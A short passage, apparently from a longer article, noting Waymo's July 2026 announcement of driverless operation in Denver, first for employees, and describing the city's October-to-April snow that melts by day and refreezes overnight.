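Denver could provide both numbers. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving there with nobody at the wheel, at first only for its employees. Snow falls in the city from about October to April, and it often melts in the sun by day and refreezes overnight.
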